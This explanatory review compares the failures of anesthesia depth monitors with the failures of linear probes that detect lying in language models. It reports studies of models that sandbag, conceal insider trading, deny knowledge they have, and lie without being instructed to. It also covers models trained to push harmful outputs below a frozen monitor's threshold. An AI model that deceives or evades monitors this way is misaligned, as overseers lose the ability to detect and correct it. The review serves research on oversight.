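When Kashkooli's team trained the classifier only on recordings with sevoflurane alone, it recognized 87% of general anesthesia with that drug. When patients also received ketamine, it recognized only 43% (95% confidence interval 19–67%) and classified most of the rest as sedation. After the team added recordings with both drugs to the training data, it recognized 91% of general anesthesia with the combination. The extra data did not make it worse on sevoflurane alone, where a combined score for cases caught and cases correctly cleared rose from 0.84 to 0.91.

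The sevoflurane-only classifier failed even though Kashkooli and colleagues had chosen its eight EEG features because they separated the states on both visits, including the one with ketamine. So the classifier also needed examples of how ketamine changed the values of those features.

The team concluded that monitors need drug-specific models. Their results fit a weaker conclusion better, since a single classifier trained on both conditions worked on both. However, performance on sevoflurane fell sharply when the team used a broader set of features. The team also tested only 12 young volunteers and never gave ketamine alone.

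In *Frontal electroencephalogram based drug, sex, and age independent sedation level prediction* (2020), Ramaswamy, Kuizenga and colleagues tried to build one sedation predictor for several drugs. They pooled 204 recordings from 66 healthy volunteers who had received propofol, sevoflurane or dexmedetomidine, with or without the opioid remifentanil. They computed 44 features from each recording and trained several kinds of classifier to tell awake volunteers from deeply sedated ones, excluding the levels in between. The best classifier, which combined many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.88, compared with at most 0.74 for any single feature.

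"Drug independent" here means that the predictor worked across a pool of drugs that were all in its training data. Ramaswamy's team never held one drug out of training and then tested on it, so the AUC of 0.88 does not show how well the predictor would work on a new drug. The paper is also inconsistent about whether each test left out a whole person or just one recording. If each test left out just one recording, the predictor may have trained on other sessions from the same volunteer, which would make the test easier.

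They did test the classifier on age groups and sexes held out of training, and it performed worse on them. Its AUC was 0.88 or 0.89 when trained and tested within one age group, but between 0.73 and 0.83 when trained on one age group and tested on another. Training on one sex and testing on the other reduced it from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Despite the title, the abstract concludes that performance is "drug, sex, and age specific".

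In these three studies, only Kashkooli's first classifier was tested on a drug class missing from its training data, and it missed more than half the cases. Retraining fixed the problem, but only because the team already knew which drug to add. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* notes that open models for anesthetic depth still lack prospective clinical evaluation, so there is also little evidence on how such classifiers would perform in routine hospital use.

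### An index based on a model of the cortex

Another approach uses a mathematical model of how groups of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the cortex affect one another. The model predicts the general form of the EEG, and researchers fit it to a patient's recording to estimate how the cortex is responding. One such estimate is the composite cortical state. Its form comes from a theory of the cortex rather than a regression on recordings made mostly under GABAergic drugs, so it might carry over to other drugs better than BIS does.

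The xenon trial by McGuigan and colleagues offers some support, because the composite cortical state was one of two measurements that rose as patients woke up from either gas. The other was the spectral edge frequency, the frequency below which 95% of the EEG's power lies. It involves no model of the cortex, so the trial gives little reason to credit the theory for the result. A rise during waking is also a weak test, because a useful index needs to have about the same value at the same stage of waking whichever gas the patient received. The trial was too small to establish that.

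### Monitoring the dose instead of the brain

Anesthetists can measure the concentration of an inhaled anesthetic at the end of each exhalation, which approximates its concentration in the blood. They express this measurement as a multiple of the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts. Each gas has its own MAC, so the scale accounts for differences in potency.

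Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2011), in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population*, compared this measurement with BIS in a trial called BAG-RECALL. They randomly assigned 6,041 patients at high risk of awareness, at three medical centers, to one of two protocols. One had an alarm that sounded when BIS went below 40 or above 60, and the other had an alarm for gas concentrations below 0.7 or above 1.3 MAC. Staff in both groups also had training and checklists. Interviews after surgery found these numbers of cases:

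| | BIS alarm (2,861 interviewed) | Gas alarm (2,852 interviewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Definite awareness | 7 (0.24%) | 2 (0.07%) |
| Definite or possible awareness | 19 (0.66%) | 8 (0.28%) |

Avidan's team had expected BIS to do better, but it did not. It is less clear whether it did worse. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in definite awareness ran from 0.03 percentage points in favor of BIS to 0.38 against it. For definite or possible awareness, the interval excluded zero, running from 0.03 to 0.74 points against BIS. But there were only 27 such cases, and the team had designed its statistical test to detect an advantage for BIS, not a disadvantage. The two groups received similar amounts of anesthetic.

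The trial compared BIS with an alarm that needs a measurable gas, so it mostly shows how BIS performs with the class of drugs its developers used. It did not test either method with ketamine or dexmedetomidine. But it shows that even in conditions that should suit BIS, BIS has no clear advantage over measuring the dose.

BIS looks better when it is compared with a weaker alternative. A tutorial from WFSA, the world federation of anesthesia societies, summarizes the other main trials. In B-Aware, which compared BIS with routine care, 2 patients (0.17%) in the BIS group were aware during surgery, compared with 11 (0.91%) in the routine-care group. B-Unaware compared BIS with a gas alarm and found two cases of awareness in each group. In most of B-Unaware's definite or possible cases, BIS was below 60 around the time the patient was probably aware.

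The Michigan Awareness Control Study, with about 20,000 patients, also found no significant difference between BIS and gas alarms. However, 36% of the patients assigned to BIS had no BIS data. A later analysis found less awareness among patients whom staff had actually monitored with BIS than among patients with neither kind of alarm. A Cochrane review that combined eight trials similarly found that BIS reduces awareness compared with watching for clinical signs, but not compared with a gas alarm.

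Gas alarms cannot help when the anesthetic is given only intravenously, because there is no gas to measure. Anesthetists can use a pump that estimates the drug's concentration from the dose, but people differ considerably in how much they need. A British national audit found that intravenous anesthesia accounted for a disproportionate share of awareness cases. In a Chinese trial of intravenous anesthesia, awareness was 78% less common with BIS than without it, although WFSA notes that other trials have not yet replicated this. BIS may therefore be most useful when anesthetists know least about how much of the drug is reaching the brain.

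### Better ways to tell whether someone is conscious

BAG-RECALL measured awareness by asking patients afterward what they remembered. Anesthetists often do this with the modified Brice questionnaire, which asks about the last thing a patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking and anything in between. Measured this way, awareness occurs in about 1 or 2 of every 1,000 general anesthetics. But memory fails before responsiveness does, as in the 1997 volunteers, so interviews miss patients who were awake but don't remember it.

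In the isolated forearm technique, a cuff like the one in Schuller's experiment with awake volunteers keeps one hand unparalyzed, and the anesthetist asks the patient to move it during the operation. Chauhan and Khan report a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. Results varied widely between studies, and only seven were randomized trials, so the figure is approximate, but it is more than a hundred times the rate found by interviews. A monitor's apparent accuracy can therefore depend heavily on which test it is judged against.

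Neither test can rule out dreamlike experience like that of some of Wehrman's volunteers. Chauhan and Khan use "connectedness" to mean experience of one's surroundings, which a dreaming person lacks. In one study they cite, everyone who woke from ketamine reported long, vivid dreams unrelated to their surroundings, while nobody did after propofol or xenon. The result for propofol may depend on the dose, since most of the men in the awakening experiments described earlier had been experiencing something while unresponsive.

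The perturbational complexity index provides evidence without requiring patients to respond or remember. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record how the response spreads, and measure how far the recording can be compressed, as one would compress a computer file. The index is higher when the response varies across the cortex and over time, because such a response is harder to compress than one that stays in one place or looks the same everywhere. Under ketamine, the index remains close to its waking level even when people are unresponsive.

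A simpler measurement, how steeply the EEG's power declines from slow to fast frequencies, shows a similar difference between drugs. The decline becomes much steeper as people lose consciousness with propofol or xenon, but stays close to its waking steepness with ketamine. A single forehead electrode can measure it, but muscle activity distorts it much as it distorts BIS.

A high BIS reading under ketamine may therefore correctly indicate that the patient is having some kind of experience, even if the patient can't respond. This is a weak defense of BIS, since nobody has shown that the index tracks the dreams. It also can't explain the errors with xenon, because those patients were answering a voice.

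A measure of connectedness would be more useful in surgery. In awake people, signals from the front of the brain to the back dominate those traveling the other way. Ketamine, propofol and sevoflurane all reduce this frontal influence, though they affect brain waves differently. The ketamine evidence comes mainly from one research group, which studied 30 surgical patients and later published an analysis of 28. Measuring the effect requires at least one electrode toward the back of the head, but commercial depth monitors have electrodes only on the forehead. Researchers currently compute the measure after the recording, so anesthetists cannot yet use it during an operation.

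### Current guidance

OpenAnesthesia advises treating an index as only one part of the assessment. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) cautions against directly comparing BIS values from patients sedated with dexmedetomidine and patients sedated with propofol.

The advice on ketamine is more detailed because anesthetists now often use it alongside other drugs. Chauhan and Khan describe a trial in which patients on propofol had a BIS near 40. A single ketamine dose of 0.5 mg/kg raised the average to 63.5, while patients given 0.2 mg/kg averaged 42.0, about the same as with salt water. Another trial compared hourly doses with a continuous infusion of the same total amount. The hourly doses raised BIS more, and because of this error in the index, those patients received more of the anesthetic gas desflurane to keep BIS below 60.

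Slow infusions do not always avoid the problem. Some European anesthetists replace the usual ketamine mixture with esketamine, one of the molecule's two mirror-image forms. In an analysis of 103 trial patients on sevoflurane, an esketamine infusion of 0.25 mg per kilogram per hour raised BIS by about 11 points after 45 minutes and 12 after an hour. At one hour, 54% of the patients on that dose had readings above 60. Half the dose raised BIS by about 6 points in an hour. An anesthetist who checks the number only occasionally may not connect such a gradual rise with the drug.

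When BIS rises after ketamine, Chauhan and Khan advise anesthetists to consider a drug effect before assuming that the patient is waking up. They recommend checking the concentration of the main anesthetic, the raw EEG, how strongly the surgery is stimulating the patient, and whether a muscle relaxant could be hiding movement. If ketamine is the main anesthetic, they advise against relying on BIS alone to judge the patient's state. They suggest that future monitors could compare each patient's EEG with a recording made before the drug was given, but nobody has yet validated that method for ketamine.

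## How exactly can a change of mechanism break a probe?

When Abel and colleagues applied their propofol classifiers to patients on sevoflurane, the ranking of conscious and unconscious moments carried over better than the threshold did. A threshold can fail even when the ranking holds because it depends on the scores' absolute values, not just their order. A simple geometric model makes this difference precise and gives rough estimates of how many lies a probe will miss after a given change.

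### The Gaussian model

Each list of activations is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Suppose that a language model's honest answers form one cloud of points and its lies form another. Assume that both clouds are the same size and round (equally spread out in every direction), and that their points thin out from the center along a Gaussian bell curve. The distance between the centers, measured in standard deviations of that curve, then determines on its own how easy the clouds are to tell apart. Researchers in signal detection theory call this distance d′ ("d-prime").

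A linear probe scores a point by its position along one direction, set by the probe's weights. In the best case, this direction runs straight from the honest center to the lying center. If the honest scores in that case average 0, the lies' scores average d′, and both sets have a standard deviation of 1.

The AUROC follows in three steps. Pick one lie and one honest answer at random, and subtract the honest score from the lie's score. On average the difference is d′. The variances of two independent scores add up, so the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The lie outranks the honest answer whenever the difference is above zero, and zero is d′/√2 standard deviations below the average. So

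AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Recall needs a threshold as well. In a standard bell curve, 1% of cases lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest answers. The share of lies above it is

recall = Φ(d′ − 2.33)

Suppose that a new mechanism produces the lies, and that the line between the two centers turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction but stays the same length. The probe still measures in the old direction, along which the centers are now only d′ cos θ apart. Because the clouds are round, the scores within each cloud are as spread out as before. The separation in the scores therefore falls from d′ to d′ cos θ.

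Tsatsos (2026) derives the same rule in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* and treats it as a reference point rather than a description of real activations.

### A worked example

The table assumes a probe with d′ = 3 and a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers. In the rows with an angle, the honest cloud stays in place and the lying cloud rotates around it. In the last row, both clouds move 1.5 units down the probe's scale without rotating.

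| Change | Separation in the scores | AUROC | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| Turn of 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 | 61% | 1% |
| Turn of 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% | 1% |
| Turn of 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
| Turn of 120° | −1.5 | 0.14 | Under 0.01% | 1% |
| Both clouds down by 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 20% | Under 0.01% |

AUROC changes slowly near the top of its range. A turn of 30° lowers it by less than 0.02 but raises the share of lies the probe misses from 25% to 39%. At 60°, an AUROC of 0.86 may still look respectable in a results table, but the probe misses four lies in five.

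In the last row, the alarm fails as badly as it does at 60°, but AUROC doesn't change. AUROC measures how lies score relative to honest answers, and both sets of scores have dropped by the same amount. The only visible symptom is that false alarms almost stop, which an operator could easily mistake for good news. If the clouds moved up by 1.5 instead, the probe would catch 99% of lies but also flag 20% of honest answers.

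The repairs also differ. After a shift, a developer can restore the 75% recall by resetting the threshold, which requires only a fresh set of honest answers. No threshold can restore the separation lost in a turn, so the developer has to train new weights using labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

At a fixed threshold, recall and the false-positive rate depend on the point the clouds rotate around as well as the angle. If the clouds rotate by 60° around the midpoint between them instead of the honest center, AUROC is still 0.86, but recall is 47% and the false-positive rate is 6%.

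The formulas come fairly close to at least one measured result. The median AUROC of 0.91 in *Telling FIBS* corresponds to a d′ of 1.9. At a false-positive rate of 2%, this predicts a recall of about 44%, compared with the measured median of 40%. This is only a rough check, since the two medians may come from different models.

Other experiments confirm that AUROC can understate the damage. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), moving probes to a different language model lowered recall more than AUROC. On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and harmless answers, recall at a 10% false-positive rate was 82% for probes used on the model they were trained on and 55% for probes moved without recalibration.

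### A shifted scale

Both clouds of activations shift along the probe's direction, so the probe still ranks cases correctly, but its original threshold no longer works. The clinical parallel is dexmedetomidine. BIS still fell as sedation with this drug deepened, but it was lower at each level of sedation than with propofol.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes language models trained to lower their scores on a frozen probe for harmful text. The scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed boundary. The models continued to give harmful answers, and a newly trained probe could still distinguish them from harmless ones. The geometry closely resembles that of the dexmedetomidine case, but the cause differs because training pushed directly against the monitor.

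Scales can also shift without any such pressure. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones in textbook prose. They tested the probes on other exam questions in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. On average across four small language models, AUROC was 0.78 in textbook prose and about 0.10 lower in the three new styles. But for one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 in one style to 1.00 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that variation may be noise, because each style had only 200 test cases.

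In Tsatsos's experiments, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe requests in one test set caught only 19% to 34% of those in another, where unsafe requests had lower scores. The scores also separated unsafe requests from safe ones less well in the second set, as measured by AUROC, so the change was not purely a shift in scores.

### A turned direction

After the mechanism changes, a probe can fail because the activations still distinguish lies from honest answers, but along a different direction from the one it uses. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios involving deception. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, the probe's AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869, even though it was restricted to the 100 directions in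 which the role-play activations varied most. Those directions therefore contained the information needed to detect sandbagging, but the role-play probe weighted them wrongly. In the Gaussian model, the gap between the two scores corresponds to the direction turning by about 76°, though Yoo and Skapars did not measure an angle.

They also showed that the role-play data could have produced a better probe. When they limited training to about 14 well-chosen directions, a probe with weights fitted only to role-play reached an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging. This score is an upper limit, because choosing those directions required labelled sandbagging examples, which a developer wouldn't have for an unknown kind of lie. The result suggests that the original fit went wrong by relying on features peculiar to role-play.

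*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) describes a similar pattern in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes did well when their training and test data came from the same source, but largely failed to separate correct from incorrect answers when the training data came from a different task.

Activations can turn without any change in behavior. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that if two language models give identical outputs for every input, then under standard technical conditions the final-layer activations of one are an affine transformation (some combination of turning, stretching and shifting) of the other's. A frozen probe could therefore fail on a new model that behaves exactly like the old one.

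Xenon is the closest clinical match, though a loose one. The recordings from the Melbourne trial contained signs of waking that BIS largely failed to use, but BIS did eventually rise, which it would not have done after a full 90° turn. Another result from the trial is closer to a shifted scale. McGuigan and colleagues report that the spectral edge frequency rose during waking from either gas but was significantly lower with xenon for most of that time.

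### A reversed sign

When θ exceeds 90°, cos θ is negative, so lies score lower than honest answers on average. Lowering the threshold then flags honest answers faster than lies. Reversing the probe's output would help, but only if the user knows which mechanism is active.

Ketamine added to propofol is the usual clinical example, because BIS can rise when it should fall. The example fits only if the patient is in fact more deeply anesthetized. Linassi, Troyas and colleagues (2024) assume this in *Effect of Ketamine on the Bispectral Index, Spectral Edge Frequency*. *Propofol Target-Controlled Infusion with the Eleveld Model in Opioid-Sparing and Opioid-Free Anaesthesia*, a review, points out that their study had no independent measure of depth. The review also cites a 1995 study in which the two drugs' hypnotic effects were additive, which makes the assumption plausible.

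The reversal also depends on the drug's concentration. Linassi's team found that after a ketamine dose of about 0.57 mg/kg, BIS rose at lower concentrations but did not follow the same pattern at higher ones. A reversal that occurs only at some concentrations is harder to correct for than a consistent one.

The standard instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.374, below the 0.5 expected by chance, on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures language models to lie. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on each of their ten test datasets, and these reached at least 0.993 on nine of them. If this part of MASK was among the nine, the Gaussian model implies that the direction turned by at most 98°, just past a right angle. The probe's direction would then be mostly unrelated to this kind of lie and would point only slightly the wrong way. This would make it a loose match for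 ketamine, which can raise BIS by more than 20 points.

### A proxy that no longer accompanies the state

A probe that relies on a proxy can miss attacks in one setting and raise false alarms in another. Suppose that alarming words contribute 2 of the 3 units of separation in a probe for harmful requests, and that only the remaining unit reflects harmful intent. If an attacker avoids those words, the separation drops to 1, AUROC falls to 0.76, and recall falls to 9%. If harmless requests also contain the words, AUROC is again 0.76, but recall stays at 75% and the probe flags 37% of harmless requests.

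Muscle activity was such a proxy for BIS. When relaxants removed that activity in awake volunteers, BIS fell. The example fits well as a case of relying on a proxy, although BIS also uses brain waves and did not fall to zero. For AI, Tsatsos cites work by Wang and colleagues, who found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data.

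This form overlaps with the other three because they describe what happens to the scores, and a lost proxy is a reason for it. The line between the centers turns when a proxy disappears from only one class, and the scale shifts when it disappears from both. Yoo and Skapars's probe may be an example of both a turned direction and a lost proxy, if it relied on features peculiar to role-play.

BIS applies different rules to different parts of its scale, so no single angle describes how far a drug has turned the EEG away from what BIS measures. This is another reason all the clinical matches are only analogies.

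### Where real activations depart from the model

Tsatsos tested the cosine rule directly on four families of language models. In each family, the direction separating harmless from harmful requests turned by 30° to 35° after developers trained the model further on a stronger model's reasoning. A frozen probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a refitted probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% the rule predicted.

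Tsatsos explains that movement perpendicular to a probe's weights does not change the probe's score. A single probe on 4,096 activations responds to one direction, so points can move in the 4,095 perpendicular directions without changing the score. Lee and Kondor formalize this by treating two points as equivalent if every probe in a given set gives them the same score.

Suppose we apply the probe with d′ = 3 to a new model. The centers are as far apart as before along the probe's weights, but they have also moved apart in a perpendicular direction, enough to turn the line between them by 30°. The scores are unchanged, so recall is still 75%, although estimating it from the angle would give 61%.

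This explains how a probe can lose nothing, but does not fully explain how one can keep a larger *share* than cos θ. With round clouds, a refitted probe would use the new perpendicular gap and reach a d′ of 3.5, so the frozen probe's 3 would again be 87% of what was available, as the rule predicts. The share can exceed that prediction if the clouds are not round, for example if they are very wide in the perpendicular direction, because the new gap is then of little use even to a refitted probe.

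The evidence for this departure is modest. The frozen probes beat the prediction in all four families, but in three the 95% interval for the difference included zero. When the further training was ordinary instruction tuning, the probes beat the prediction in two families and fell below it in the other two. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

Measuring the angle is also harder than in the model, because the result depends on how the activations are scaled. A few activations in a language model are far larger than the rest and can dominate the calculation. When Tsatsos left the activations unscaled, the cosine for one family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 (51° to 8°) depending on which requests were included. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation gave stable results.

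Honest answers also don't always form a single cluster. Mishra and colleagues found that their probes systematically rejected correct statements that contained an explicit negation. A group like this can fall on the wrong side of the threshold while the average figures look acceptable, and neither d′ nor AUROC shows it.

Finally, the Gaussian model holds d′ constant, but a new mechanism may also bring the clouds closer together. A frozen probe could score low for this reason or because the direction has turned. Training a new probe on the new cases helps to tell which. If the new probe does well, the direction has turned. If it also does badly, the layer may no longer contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

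## Does a probe trained on instructed lying catch other kinds of lying?

Sometimes it does. On the same model, a probe trained on instruction pairs can detect one kind of lie almost perfectly but score another kind as less deceptive than honest answers. Researchers have two main explanations. Each kind of lying may leave its own trace in the activations, or all kinds may share a trace that a probe trained on instruction pairs detects poorly.

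### The original result and its correction

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and tested it on scenarios very different from simple factual statements. In these scenarios, the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on a safety test (sandbagging), or played a character with something to gain from deceiving someone. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as insider trading and sandbagging.

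On the role-playing scenarios, the corrected recall is 73.2%, down from 96%. The published method averages the probe's token scores over an answer and compares that average with the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled from all the harmless answers. They note that one might not expect this difference to matter much, but Goldowsky-Dill's team had already warned that small changes, such as the choice of layer, could make recall vary widely.

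A recall of 73% is still good for a probe trained only on short factual statements. Cooney's team also found that the method works fairly well on a broader set of prompted lies. They asked 31 open-weight models trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. The instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, and its accuracy tended to be higher on more capable models.

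Cooney's team cite 2025 work in which Rowan Wang and colleagues found that probes of this type did poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One possible reason was that the method breaks down on more capable models. The trend across the 31 models counts against this, so the cause may be something specific to Haiku or to the lies in that test.

In the trivia test, however, every lie follows a prompt that encourages lying, and every honest answer follows one that encourages honesty. A probe trained to tell two instructions apart could therefore do well just by recognizing which kind of prompt the model received.

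Cooney's team removed that clue in another experiment. They told Qwen 3.5 27B the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing this if asked. Using the same prompt throughout, they compared its denials with its honest answers to similar questions, such as whether it knew the user's age. The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, and its AUROC was 0.68. Another probe, which the team had trained on the model's yes-or-no reply to the follow-up question "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The activations therefore contained usable information about these lies.

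### Matching the instructions to the lie

Better instructions might help if the default ones are the problem. Across their 2,000 probes, Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions mattered far more than anything else they varied. They found the same when they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

They then kept everything else fixed and had a language model write 57 pairs of instructions. Sixteen pairs each targeted one type of deception, such as bluffing, evasion or forgery. The concealment pair, for example, told the model either to be open about the basis for its claims or to hide it. Another 34 pairs reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven were controls for harmless behavior such as joking.

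The team tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of answers from Gemma 2 9B. The "best matched" column gives the AUROC of whichever targeted probe did best on that dataset:

| Test dataset | Default probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (persuading a user of something false) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
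| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The team chose the best single probe using 150 examples kept out of the final test. It averaged 0.721, so no single pair of instructions came close to covering every dataset. The default probe was also near chance on sandbagging, where Goldowsky-Dill's team had reported excellent results with a larger model, so good results with one model evidently don't guarantee them with another.

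The 0.797 is optimistic because the team ran all the targeted probes on each dataset and kept the one that scored highest. A developer could do this only with labelled examples of the lies the probe is supposed to catch. Taking the highest of 16 scores also favours probes that did well by chance.

To see how much of the best probe's advantage was luck, the team split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and tested all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Its advantage was therefore partly real, but identifying the best probe required labelled lies from the same dataset.

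A second experiment tested whether a developer could choose the right probe in advance. Natarajan's team generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception, using different wording from the training instructions. The probe for the matching type ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the default probe in 12. Knowing the type of lie therefore helps, though not reliably. But the team created these datasets by telling the model to deceive, so the results show that a probe can still work when the instructions are reworded, not that it can detect uninstructed lies.

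Even perfect matching would miss most lies at a low false-positive rate. In the Gaussian model, its AUROC of 0.797 corresponds to catching about one lie in eight at a false-positive rate of 1%. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset were almost perfect on nine of the ten datasets, so the information was available to a linear probe. Natarajan's team recommends that organizations choose probes matched to the kinds of deception that worry them most. This is better than relying on the default probe, but the team's results do not show that a matched probe would be good enough to use alone.

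### Lying without an instruction

A deployed model that deceives its users will usually do so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a scenario, stated a true fact and asked a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, and another language model judged whether it had deceived.

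| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Instructed lies | Spontaneous lies | 0.918 | 0.893 |

The probe trained on spontaneous lies performed almost as well on instructed ones, while the probe trained on instructed lies showed a larger drop on spontaneous ones. The 0.918 is also a favorable figure because it comes from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt, the version that transferred best.

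Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect lies with more obvious traces. Noisier labels might also have kept the probe from relying on quirks of its training scenarios. A simpler possibility is that almost any probe can detect instructed lies. If instructed lies and honest answers are eight standard deviations apart, a probe that captures only half of that separation still has an AUROC above 0.99.

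The instructed and spontaneous directions partly overlapped, with a cosine of 0.519 for making things up and 0.435 for leaving things out. Unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.01. Luikham also tested whether the overlap affects behavior by subtracting the instructed direction from the activations while the model answered. This turned 97% of the spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, while subtracting random directions turned 35% on average. The number of fabrications was small, but the result suggests that the part the directions share helps cause the lies.

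The overlap did not extend to the type of lie. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It correctly labelled 99.5% of honest answers, so it was probably labelling many of the lies as honest. A classifier trained on spontaneous examples correctly labelled 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

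All of this comes from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gap for activation-based detectors on two other Llama models. The detectors separated prompted lies from truthful answers with an AUC of 0.90 to 1.00, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for lies the models told without added instruction. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

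The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies the detector missed were subtle. Their subtlety may also explain why the result differs from Luikham's, where the scenarios gave the model a clear incentive to lie and the judge had to recognize the lie from the text. But human readers are most likely to miss subtle lies, so a probe would be most useful for catching them.

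### Denying knowledge

Kretschmar and colleagues built the largest collection of such tests, Liars' Bench, in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets. Instruction-pair probes had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of these datasets.

The hardest dataset concerns hazardous knowledge. The model is given a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject and has to say only whether it knows the answer. A "no" counts as a lie if the model answered correctly in other tests. On Llama 3.3 70B the instruction-pair probe's AUROC was 0.12, which means that it rated an honest response as more deceptive than a lie in about 88% of comparisons.

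In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same reversal in Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They tested several kinds of probe, trained partly on lies that contradict information in the prompt. Most scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on denied knowledge. They conclude that the model represents denied knowledge in the opposite direction from a simple fabrication.

A more mundane explanation, from Al Zami and colleagues, is that a probe can have an AUROC near 0.9 or near 0.1 on this dataset merely because it happens to give high or low scores to denials such as "I do not know the answer". Such denials made up 125 of Llama's 139 lies but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial has an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

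This fits what happened when Al Zami's team trained the same kind of probe at layer 40 instead of layer 20. Its AUROC rose from 0.109 to 0.936, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. This is an extreme case of a probe's ranking carrying over when its threshold does not.

To remove the effect of wording, the team compared only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The layer 40 probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, not far above 0.733, the top of the range for random directions. Some of the remaining signal may reflect whether the model knew the answer, but the probe may also have picked up on differences between the questions, since the lies and honest denials were replies to different ones.

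Moustafa's team also trained a probe on half of the denied-knowledge answers and tested it on the rest, where it reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95. This probe could have learned to recognize denials too, so the result is only limited evidence that the activations clearly mark the lie and that other probes look in the wrong place.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also doubtful. In a related dataset, models choose wrong answers to hazardous questions under pressure. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, and its answers differed from the key for 34% of Llama's supposed lies and 13% of its supposedly honest answers. The checker makes mistakes too, but some of a probe's apparent errors on this dataset may be correct classifications.

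### Fiction and role-play

Instruction-pair probes also raise false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Parrack and colleagues that found these probes often flag fiction writing and role-play as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe did the same. The probes may be detecting whether a model is reporting facts or inventing things, a difference that the instruction "Pretend you are a deceptive person" would also produce.

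One of Natarajan's examples suggests another possibility, that the default probe may react to a model not doing what its role requires. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with an instruction to state the opposite of the truth correctly scored it as honest.

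To test this idea, Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. In the second, both the true and the false answers followed the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer indicated which answers were true.

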